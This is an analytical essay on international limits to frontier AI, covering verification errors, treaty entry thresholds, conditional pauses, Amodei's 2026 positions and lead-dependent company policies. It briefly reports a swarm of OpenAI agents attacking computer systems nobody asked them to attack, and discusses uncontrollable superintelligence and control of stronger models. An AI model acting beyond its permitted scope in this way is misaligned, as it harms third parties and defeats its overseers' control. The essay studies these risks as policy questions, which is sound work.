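At any error rate above zero, however small, two states that follow tit-for-tat will each restrain only half the time in the long run. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat does badly at even the lowest error rates. *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) gives the usual payoffs as 5 for racing while the other restrains, 3 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, and 0 for restraint alone. With those payoffs, the two states average 2.25 each, the same as if they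 had tossed coins.

A low error rate does buy time, though. The last column shows a more forgiving rule:

| Misreadings per round | Restraint after 4 rounds | After 12 rounds | In the long run | In the long run, if each forgives one breach in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 89% | 50% | 98% |
| 5% | 83% | 64% | 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 70% | 53% | 50% | 86% |

With quarterly reviews, 12 rounds take three years. By then, an agreement with a 1 per cent error rate would still be working fairly well, but one with the 10 per cent rate from the inspection example would have nearly collapsed. These figures assume that a state is as likely to miss a breach as to see one that didn't happen. If every error were a false alarm, restraint would eventually disappear.

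### Remedies and what they cost

The last column's rule is generous tit-for-tat, which always answers restraint with restraint but lets some breaches go unpunished. With Grim's payoffs, a state can forgive at most one breach in three without encouraging cheating. If B cheats once, it gets 5 instead of 3. When B returns to restraint in the next round, A punishes it with a probability of two thirds, so B can expect 1 instead of 3. The gain and the loss are both 2, so B would benefit from occasional cheating if A forgave more often.

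Forgiveness also helps a state that cheats all the time. If B always cheats, it soon gets only 1 a round against strict tit-for-tat but averages 2.33 against the generous version, while A's average falls from 1 to 0.67. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations in which players sometimes punished one partner for another's breach. A single constant cheat eventually destroyed cooperation among 24 players who followed tit-for-tat. When the players forgave one breach in three, the damage stayed close to the cheat, but more forgiveness also raised the cheat's payoff.

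In an AI race, a state may not be able to forgive even one breach in three. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 5 to 5.5, state A can forgive only one breach in six, and if it rises to 6, A can forgive none.

Contrition works better than generosity for some errors. A state that has broken its promise by mistake accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, and both states then return to restraint. This gives states little opportunity to profit from deliberate cheating, because a state that cheats and then accepts its punishment gets payoffs of 5 and 0 over two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that contrition restored cooperation faster than generosity did when the other players had also adapted to errors.

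But a contrite state has to know that it was at fault. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) points out that the rule restores cooperation after a mistaken action but not after a mistaken perception. If B wrongly believes that A cheated, A has nothing to apologise for and treats B's punishment as the first offence.

*Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023) examines which rules work when each side blames the other. The successful rules end the punishment without waiting for an apology, for instance by returning to restraint after one round in which both sides have raced. The paper applies this to China's suppression of the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Washington and Beijing never agreed on who was to blame, but they resumed cooperation after a limited period of punishing each other.

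Another of these rules calls for a response only after two apparent breaches in a row. If false alarms are independent and occur 10 per cent of the time, two in a row occur only 1 per cent of the time. However, a rival can exploit this rule by cheating every second round, which never triggers a response. The rival then averages 4 a round, more than it would get from honest restraint, while its victim averages 1.5.

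A proportionate response limits the damage from a false alarm. In the earlier public-goods example, B gains by cheating if A answers each missing unit by withdrawing less than 0.43 of its own. If A withdraws at least that much, B has no reason to cheat, and each round of retaliation after a false alarm is smaller than the last. But the minimum response rises with the value of a lead:

| Value of a lead, per unit | Smallest response that deters cheating | Total restraint lost after one imaginary missing unit |
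|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0.75 units |
| 1 | 76% | 3.25 units |
| 5 | 93% | 13.25 units |

When a lead in AI is very valuable, a mild response to suspected cheating encourages more of it, but a firm response can cause a large loss if a government has misread the evidence even slightly. Governments would then gain more from better evidence than from a better rule for retaliation.

Consultation before release allows time to get that evidence, but a country that is cheating can keep racing in the meantime. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which is shorter than in most of the 86 agreements it uses for comparison. The main reason for that period is that a country that had not signed might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

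### What Washington and Beijing could mistake for a breach

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. American officials say the restrictions are meant to protect against military uses, while Chinese officials call them an attempt to hold their country back. A new restriction would not break a cap on training, but Chinese officials could see it as proof that the United States was using the pause to extend its lead.

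Events in late 2025 resembled tit-for-tat. In September the United States extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of companies it had already blacklisted. In October China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers of chips and weapons need, and President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. After the two presidents met at the end of that month, both sides suspended their new export rules for a year. They could do so without settling who had started the dispute, much as Herrera and Kydd would advise. But progress in AI can't be reversed as easily as trade restrictions.

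Export controls also complicate verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that enforcing them would be a useful trial for tools that could later monitor an international agreement. But if American officials first use location checks to keep chips out of China, Chinese officials will have good reason to distrust the same checks in a treaty.

Copying a model's outputs is also likely to lead to accusations. A developer can improve a model cheaply by training it on a better model's answers, and in January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. Under a cap, an unexpectedly capable Chinese model might look like the product of an illegal training run when its developer had instead trained it on an American model's answers. The United States would object to both, but only an illegal training run would justify dropping the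 cap.

Neither the United States nor China can prove that it has no secret project. Asked about a pause, Vice President Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not take one, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. There are many possible hiding places, so a government that finds nothing may still suspect that it looked in the wrong place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one of them, the seabed. It finds that large training runs currently need too much hands-on maintenance to be practical there, and that inspectors would do best to watch the few companies that make pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

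Autonomous systems can also cause accidents that look like attacks. An AI agent might break into a foreign network without being told to, and the country responsible might not know about it at first. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The United States said it had used an outdated map, but the bombing set off furious protests in China. Contrition suits cases like this because the state at fault can admit the error and accept a penalty. Its contrition is more believable if it reports the accident through an agreed channel before the victim discovers it.

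### A draft clause

The following clause could replace the release terms in the invented pledge once both caps are in force:

> B breaks its cap if any developer on its territory, or any company based there, trains a model with more than 10^27 operations. If A has evidence of such a run, or of an undeclared data centre above 10 megawatts, it may ask B to explain. B must reply within 14 days and admit the panel's inspectors within 30. The panel must decide within 60 days of A's request. It may find a breach only if two kinds of evidence support the finding and their errors have different causes. Estimates made from outside count only if they exceed 2 × 10^27 operations. If B refuses inspection, the panel will find a breach. After a first finding, A may carry out one training run as large as B's, or as large as an uninspected site could have carried out. After a second finding within two years,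 A may drop its cap on 30 days' notice. Export controls, copied outputs, test scores and accidents do not release A from its cap, but either state may raise them for consultation.

Suppose satellite images now show an undeclared 300-megawatt data centre in B that has been running for five months. In the same week, a company in B releases a model far better than A's experts thought possible under the cap. A's security officials say B has cheated. B says the site serves customers and the company found better training methods.

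A site that size could hold about 300,000 H100s, which could have done about 1.6 × 10^27 operations if all of them had worked on a single run for five months. That is over the cap but below the level at which outside estimates count, and the model's test scores do not count. A therefore cannot drop its cap yet, but the undeclared site entitles it to an inspection. If the inspectors find records of ordinary customer traffic and power readings that match them, the alarm was false and the agreement stays in force. If they find a run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, A may carry out one of the same size.

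In the 60 days before the panel's decision, the site could do another 6 × 10^26 operations, more than half of a full run under the cap. A would have to consider avoiding a mistake worth allowing that much more computation.

The test also shows that the clause does not cover missing records. The inspectors might find that the company had deleted them, either to hide a breach or because it always deletes records after a month. The clause should require developers to keep records for at least a year, and it should treat missing records as a refused inspection.

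The panel could still split, since the two inspectors from each country will probably side with their own government. The chair would then decide, so A and B would need to choose a chair they both trust before either has a reason to accuse the other.

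## Proposals for AI limits that take effect when rivals join

A release clause protects two states whose caps are already in force. States also need protection before then, because a state that limits its developers while others are still deciding whether to join may fall behind and get nothing in return. Many treaties address this with an entry-into-force threshold. Governments can ratify early, but the limits bind no state until a specified set or share of states has joined.

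### What a threshold does

Take ten countries again, where a unit of restraint costs its supplier 1 and gives every country 0.2. A country that acts alone loses 0.8. Suppose instead that a treaty requires one unit from each member and takes effect only when a set number have joined:

| Members needed | Each member's result if exactly that many join | Each outsider's result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
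| 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | (no outsiders) |

With a threshold of six, a country risks nothing by ratifying first, because it has no obligations until five others ratify. Each of the six also has a reason to join, since the treaty would not start without it. But the four outsiders do better than the members, and one that joined later would drop from 1.2 to 0.4. The treaty would therefore probably stop at six members, and every government would hope to be one of the four left out. A threshold of ten leaves no country outside and gives the best result, but it lets any single country block the treaty.

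### Kyoto, Paris and the test ban

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36 per cent, rejected the protocol in 2001. Russia had about 17 per cent and the remaining industrialised countries only about 47 per cent, which gave Russia an unplanned veto. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments had adopted it.

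The Paris Agreement also required 55 states and 55 per cent of emissions, but it counted the whole world's greenhouse gases. China had about 20 per cent and the United States about 18, so the others could have met the threshold without either of them. The two joined together in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later. Its light obligations probably helped as much as its threshold, because governments gave up little by joining early.

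The 1996 test ban treaty binds no one until 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors, ratify it. This list ensures that no nuclear-armed state has to give up testing permanently while a rival remains free to test. It also gives a veto to states such as Egypt, which has no nuclear weapons, and India, which objected to being listed. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing. The treaty's supporters built its monitoring network anyway, and it has operated for years without the treaty being in force.

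A percentage threshold alone would work badly for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and everyone else 15 per cent. A 55 per cent threshold would let the limits take effect once the United States alone had joined, which is what American officials fear. To make China indispensable, the threshold would have to exceed 85 per cent, but then the treaty could not take effect until some other countries joined too. A simpler rule would require both the United States and China to join and apply a percentage only to the rest.

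Thresholds also stop protecting members once a treaty takes effect. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. The Paris Agreement stayed in force when the United States left it. An AI agreement would need a clause that suspends the limits if a named country withdraws.

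### Three proposals for AI

| Proposal | What activates the limits | Who has to be in | What outsiders face | How the limits end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to prevent superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | The United States and China forming a coalition | Those two first, then nearly everyone | Inducements, then sanctions and disruption of their projects | When developers can build superintelligence safely |
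| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | A model large enough to need audits, then a finding of unacceptable risk | Countries with such developers | No duty to accept the audits | When the risk is acceptable |
| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | Signature by the NATO countries and China, in its main scenario | The same countries | Pressure to sign | Under conditions that a new organisation sets after a fixed period |

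Scher and colleagues propose the strictest of the three agreements. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, and think a halt is the only acceptable protection against a superintelligence that people cannot control. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, and they could admit other powerful states later. Keeping the council small would make the rules easier to change, but while it had only two members, neither rival could be outvoted.

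Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and would have to approve and monitor those above 10^22. They would also ban any group of more than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At the rate used in the previous section, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the upper limit and 18 days to reach the lower one. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore complete a run that required monitoring, but it could hardly exceed the upper limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the upper limit allows. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better methods could make small models dangerous.

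By MIRI's estimates, two members can start such an agreement but cannot sustain it alone. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The founders would have roughly that long to bring in everyone else. They would offer security and access to AI for permitted uses, and would use sanctions, visa bans and chip controls to put pressure on countries that refused. As a last resort, they would disrupt projects aimed at superintelligence. Outsiders therefore could not free-ride as they do in the ten-country example.

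The proposed halt has no end date and, according to the proposal, could last for decades. The proposal acknowledges that the United States would lose its technological lead and that no government is ready to adopt the plan. It presents the halt as a goal to reach in stages, starting with weaker limits so that the two founders could test inspections before either gave up much.

### When danger is the trigger

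Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, national AI safety institutes could pause a project based on auditors' findings, regardless of what other countries were doing. The auditors would examine a developer's models, its information security and how it is run. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for oversight between 10^21 and 10^25 computing operations. Some add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, and a few add a third, above which nobody could build them.

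The weak point of this approach is that it requires a finding of danger. Britain's AI safety institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may not be able to help either. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince a policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs get further with the model's help. Other researchers would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, which would stop development when the evidence is unclear, whereas requiring a finding of danger would let it continue.

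A danger trigger could also stop one rival and not the other. The most capable models are the most likely to fail an audit, so American developers might have to pause while Chinese ones, some months behind, kept going. A matching condition avoids this because it stops both or neither. In addition, Scholefield and colleagues' early 2025 list of existing safety institutes named those of the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. Beijing would be unlikely to let a network of other countries' institutes halt its developers unless a Chinese body had an equal say.

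Two countries could combine both kinds of condition. The treaty would bind them only once both had joined, and a finding of unacceptable risk in either country would pause comparable projects in both. A government could then report a danger honestly without falling behind its rival, though it might be tempted to exaggerate one when its rival was ahead.

### How a limit would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Lennart Finke, focuses on how limits would be loosened or ended. It distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap on training, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. Finke expects the cap to be raised gradually, in a series of steps, since a high enough cap has the same effect as no cap. He judges possible conditions by whether they track the real danger, leave governments enough control, can be verified and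 have worked before, in that order of importance.

No simple condition passes all four tests. Everyone can check a fixed end date, but developers who expect the limits to lapse can use the time to prepare to race, and the renewal vote is an obvious target for lobbyists. A council of experts could follow the danger more closely, but governments might weigh unemployment or extinction differently from the council and resent its power. Finke also considers a list of technical problems that, once solved, would make further development safe, but researchers would first have to agree on the list.

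He recommends combining limits that last for a fixed period with an organisation, founded at the start, that would use that time to work out the conditions for relaxing them. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. One likely case, in his view, is that a country outside the agreement gets a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. Withdrawal would then work like an entry threshold in reverse, because it would free members from the limits when too much of the world's AI capability lies outside the agreement.

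This arrangement leaves the hardest question open when governments sign, which may make signing easier. But the leading and trailing countries would both sign without knowing what will release them from the limits, and that uncertainty matters most to whichever expects to benefit from resuming first. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead and that a state that broke the agreement would mainly damage its reputation. He mentions a stronger arrangement in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. That would make it much harder for a member to sign early and then cheat.

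### Amodei's changing position

The best-known statement in 2026 that China must join limits on AI came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January he thought a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) quotes his January essay, in which he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me".

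Anthropic moved towards a conditional position in June, when it published a report on AI systems that help build their successors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes the report as arguably the most important development that month in the company's dealings with Washington. The report discusses a pause, which an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes as conditional and collective. Leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, under the same conditions and with verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world safer.

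By September Amodei wanted to start slowing down before China agreed. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

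He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, without halting training. He proposed three steps, which could overlap. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Puel says no laboratory had promised unilateral measures of this kind before, but considers them modest.

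In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). On 6 December he wrote that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes, we should do it" (International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026). He thought such a pause was very unlikely, and especially unlikely to last, but wanted to try. He also warned against delays by the United States alone (Betz, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, 2026).

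The two statements are only partly consistent. In November he argued against a pause partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a verified global pause would remove that danger. His other reasons were that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely, and these apply equally if China also pauses.

Some of what Amodei proposed did not depend on China. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, an article in the Chinese outlet DoNews, describes the delay and the waiting periods in his November essay. The table also includes measures from his September essay and his December post:

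| Measure | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Nothing |
| Delaying Anthropic's next major training run by at least six weeks, to January 2027 | Nothing |
| Waiting 14 days before a new Anthropic model helps develop the next one | Nothing (a trial) |
| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days on self-improvement for leading developers | Legislation |
| Shared standards and limits on the pace of progress in democracies | Agreement among companies, with government support |
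| Incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses | Negotiation with China |
| A full pause | A global, verifiable agreement that includes China |

In the terms used for states' pledges, the first three rows are a base pledge and the last is a conditional increment. A company cannot bring about the increment itself, because only governments can negotiate a pause with Beijing. Amodei's promise therefore depends on the United States offering a pause and China accepting it.

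### How others replied

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the September essay on the day it appeared, according to Puel. Two days later, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) described new commitments by the leaders of "Anthropic, OpenAI, and others". In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. It did not ask any company to slow down, which made it easier to endorse than a promise to use those tools.

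Washington accepted much less than Amodei had asked for. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese presidents ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. Some in Congress wanted to go further. *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026) quotes Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, who argued that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue agents hacking its systems "any more than we do". If he is right, at least the first small steps resemble an assurance game.

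Chinese reactions to the essay were suspicious. Kresak (2026), in *‘Hidden agenda’*, reports that China took it as a "cold war" attack. His article comes from a partisan American outlet, so it is weak evidence of what officials in Beijing thought, but it fits the foreign ministry's dismissal of the debate as fear-mongering. The Fudan analysis is calmer and treats Anthropic's warnings partly as a way of positioning the company. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, the American critic Shultz (2026) similarly accuses Amodei of stirring up an AI cold war and notes that he told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China".

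Amodei wrote in his essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". That may reassure American readers, but a Chinese official would see a proposal to make the present ranking permanent. Because MIRI's agreement gives up the American lead, it would be easier for Beijing to accept than Amodei's proposal, but harder for Washington.

### A condition or an excuse

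A company or government that never wants to stop can safely promise to stop "if China does", as long as it expects China to refuse. The blog AI Impacts asks what is preventing Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind from agreeing on a pause and working out how to police it, when all four say that AI poses a huge danger. It also asks whether they just have no way to contact China's leader. These questions understate the difficulty, since the four cannot bind their own government, let alone China's. But Shultz mentions reports that Altman would attend the state dinner for President Xi in September, which would give Altman a chance to raise the idea.

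The reply to this objection is that stopping alone gains little. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American halt, and the world would then face the same danger with China in the lead. A company that stopped alone would lose its influence even sooner, because its American competitors are closer behind.

How much a country loses by slowing AI development on its own initiative depends on whether its rival also slows. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to use. It suggests starting with limits at home and then extending them abroad. *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down unilaterally, given that no other country can build a frontier model.

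Suppose the American lead is seven months and American developers work at half speed for a year, so that they make six months' worth of progress:

| Pace of Chinese developers that year | American lead at the end |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1 month |
| Three quarters of normal | 4 months |
| Half of normal | 7 months |

The slowdown uses up nearly all of the lead in the first row and none of it in the last, where a Chinese promise is unnecessary. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, but a government that waits for China before doing anything is acting as if it were the first.

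In December, Amodei expected export controls, better security at laboratories and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers) to slow China enough for democracies to develop AI more slowly. He also thought China would slow itself a little, because its rulers see AI as a political threat. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that he hoped to gain one or two extra years this way, with a smaller chance of more. Such a slowdown depends on democracies keeping their lead rather than on a rival's consent.

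The demand that China join is therefore most convincing for a full, lasting pause, because stopping alone would soon lose the lead. It is a weak reason to put off audits, short waiting periods or better security, which would reduce the lead only slightly and would be useful even if China never agreed. Anthropic's unilateral steps count in Amodei's favour here, though a six-week delay gives up far less of a lead than a pause would, and also gives the company time to protect its models from theft.

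### Steps that would tell the two apart

A sincere conditional offer requires work that would be wasted, or even embarrassing, if its maker were counting on a refusal:

| Step | Why someone looking for an excuse would avoid it |
|---|---|
| Publish exact terms: which training stops, for how long and what inspection would be enough | The rival could say yes |
| Open one's own data centres to a trial inspection by the rival's experts | It would become harder to say that verification is impossible |
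| Say what would happen to export controls during a pause | The rival would learn what it stands to gain |
| Pass a law that starts the pause once the rival's has begun and inspectors have confirmed it | The government could no longer change its mind when the condition is met |
| Rehearse a halt | Developers could no longer say that stopping is impractical |

By early December, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, whom Amodei considers essential for checking any promise about pacing. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, which is why MIRI's plan supports independent checks by each government. A trial in which Chinese experts inspected an American site and American experts inspected a Chinese one would be much stronger evidence that both countries wanted a deal.

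Export controls are harder to fit into a conditional offer. If the United States intends to keep them whatever China does, a pause would make China safer but leave it short of chips, so it may prefer to keep racing and build its own. If the United States were willing to relax some controls in return for a verified halt, it could bargain with them. Amodei's November proposal to keep the controls while seeking cooperation leaves unclear whether they are negotiable. He may be right that relaxing them is too dangerous, since China could keep the chips and abandon the pause. Even so, an offer that doesn't address the other side's main grievance is likely to fail.

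The same test applies to Chinese officials. If they think American proposals are designed to preserve a lead, they could publish their own terms for stopping, including what they would let inspectors see. If they refused an American offer and made none of their own, that would suggest their complaint about the lead is also an excuse.

Preparation matters even if agreement looks unlikely now. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* expects that an American president will one day have to decide quickly, in an emergency meeting, and that officials will use whatever plans and tools exist by then. A government that had not tested inspections by then could truthfully say it had no way to verify a pause, but it would be partly to blame. An opportunity for agreement may come sooner. According to 杨, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency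 to seek a deal on global AI safety rules, with Amodei's support.

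## Restraint that depends on holding a lead

A state that expects no agreement from its rival can still promise to slow down while it is far enough ahead. For example, A might announce that it will stop its largest training runs while it is at least six months ahead of B. Amodei's hope of gaining a year or two from an American lead is based on the same idea.

A can do this alone, without a treaty, inspectors in B's data centres or trust in B's word, and B cannot veto it. It also lets A use its lead to make its systems safe. If A reaches dangerous abilities nine months before B and carries on at full speed, it spends none of that time on safety.

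### How much of a lead a pause uses up

If A is nine months ahead and pauses for three, it will be six months ahead afterwards, provided that B keeps its normal pace. But A cannot see B's unreleased models, so its estimate might be wrong by four months in either direction. B may also learn from A's published results or steal from it. The table gives A's lead in months after a three-month pause, with minus signs where B has overtaken it:

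| What B does | If A's lead was 5 | If it was 9 | If it was 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its normal pace | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Works 50% faster by using A's published results | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Copies enough at the start to halve the gap | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Steals A's best model at the start and builds on it | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Suppose country A wants to keep a lead of at least three months over country B. If A knew that its lead was nine months and that B would keep its normal pace, it could pause for six months. If A's best estimate is still nine months but the lead might be only five, it can safely pause for only two. A could instead pause one month at a time and check B's progress before each extension, but that helps only if its information improves as it waits.

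In the last row, A loses its lead mainly because of the theft, which would have wiped out all nine months even without a pause. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight, and argues that slowing down would give laboratories time to improve their security. Suppose B has a 50 per cent chance of stealing A's best model in the coming year, and a three-month pause spent on security would cut this to 10 per cent. If any theft comes after the pause and reduces the lead to zero, A's lead will average 4.5 months without the pause and 5.4 months with it.

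### What a leader does when it knows its position

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster. The teams differ in "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing. A team with an enmity of 0 is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

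Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, so winning is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity. The follower therefore stays back as long as s is no more than d/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then:

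| Lead (d) | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% |

In this model, leaders slow down in proportion to their lead even without a promise. A promise that lapses when the lead shrinks may therefore not change what the leader does.

"Racing to the Precipice" also found that information can increase the danger. If two completely hostile teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and neither knows even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both know everything, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A leader that learns it is more than 0.5 ahead becomes more careful, but in three races out of four the lead is smaller and the leader cuts its safety. A government needs to know its lead to keep a promise that depends on it, but it can also use that knowledge to decide when to cut corners.

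The model leaves out a lot, including repeated choices, responses to rivals and binding commitments. But it shows why critics object that restraint that depends on a lead disappears when the race is closest and the temptation to skimp on safety is strongest. One reply is that safety research done during an early pause remains useful later. That is true of general methods for controlling AI, but less so of tests and safeguards built for one AI system.

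### Clauses in company policies

Some AI companies' safety policies include conditions based on their rivals' position. Anthropic's original policy had no such condition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

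The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its commitments to delay therefore depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation when Anthropic has a "highly capable" model | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
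| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| At least one such competitor cannot make that argument | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The middle row is a matching condition that requires unanimity, so it stops applying if even one developer is careless. Anthropic has promised least in the bottom row, which describes a close race against a careless rival and is probably the most dangerous of the three situations.

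Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it admits that the definition of "highly capable" has "proven difficult to operationalize". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably in part because of automated research. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July.

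According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic and an outside group with access to private data can disagree by months about Anthropic's own models, neither can be very sure how close a competitor is.

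*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay, announced in November, "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A competitor's progress could automatically end a delay under the lead clause, but it would not automatically end this one.

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said that it might loosen its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Even so, the clause lets a less careful company influence OpenAI's standards.

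In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Unlike a lead condition, this promise would restrain a follower in a close race. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and few governments would make such a promise to a military rival.

### The argument that China would catch up

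The Trump administration argues that the United States must not give up any of its lead. When Amodei called for slower development in September, President Trump responded with a series of posts about winning the AI race. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) endorsed the posts. Vice President Vance had earlier worried that China might not join a pause.

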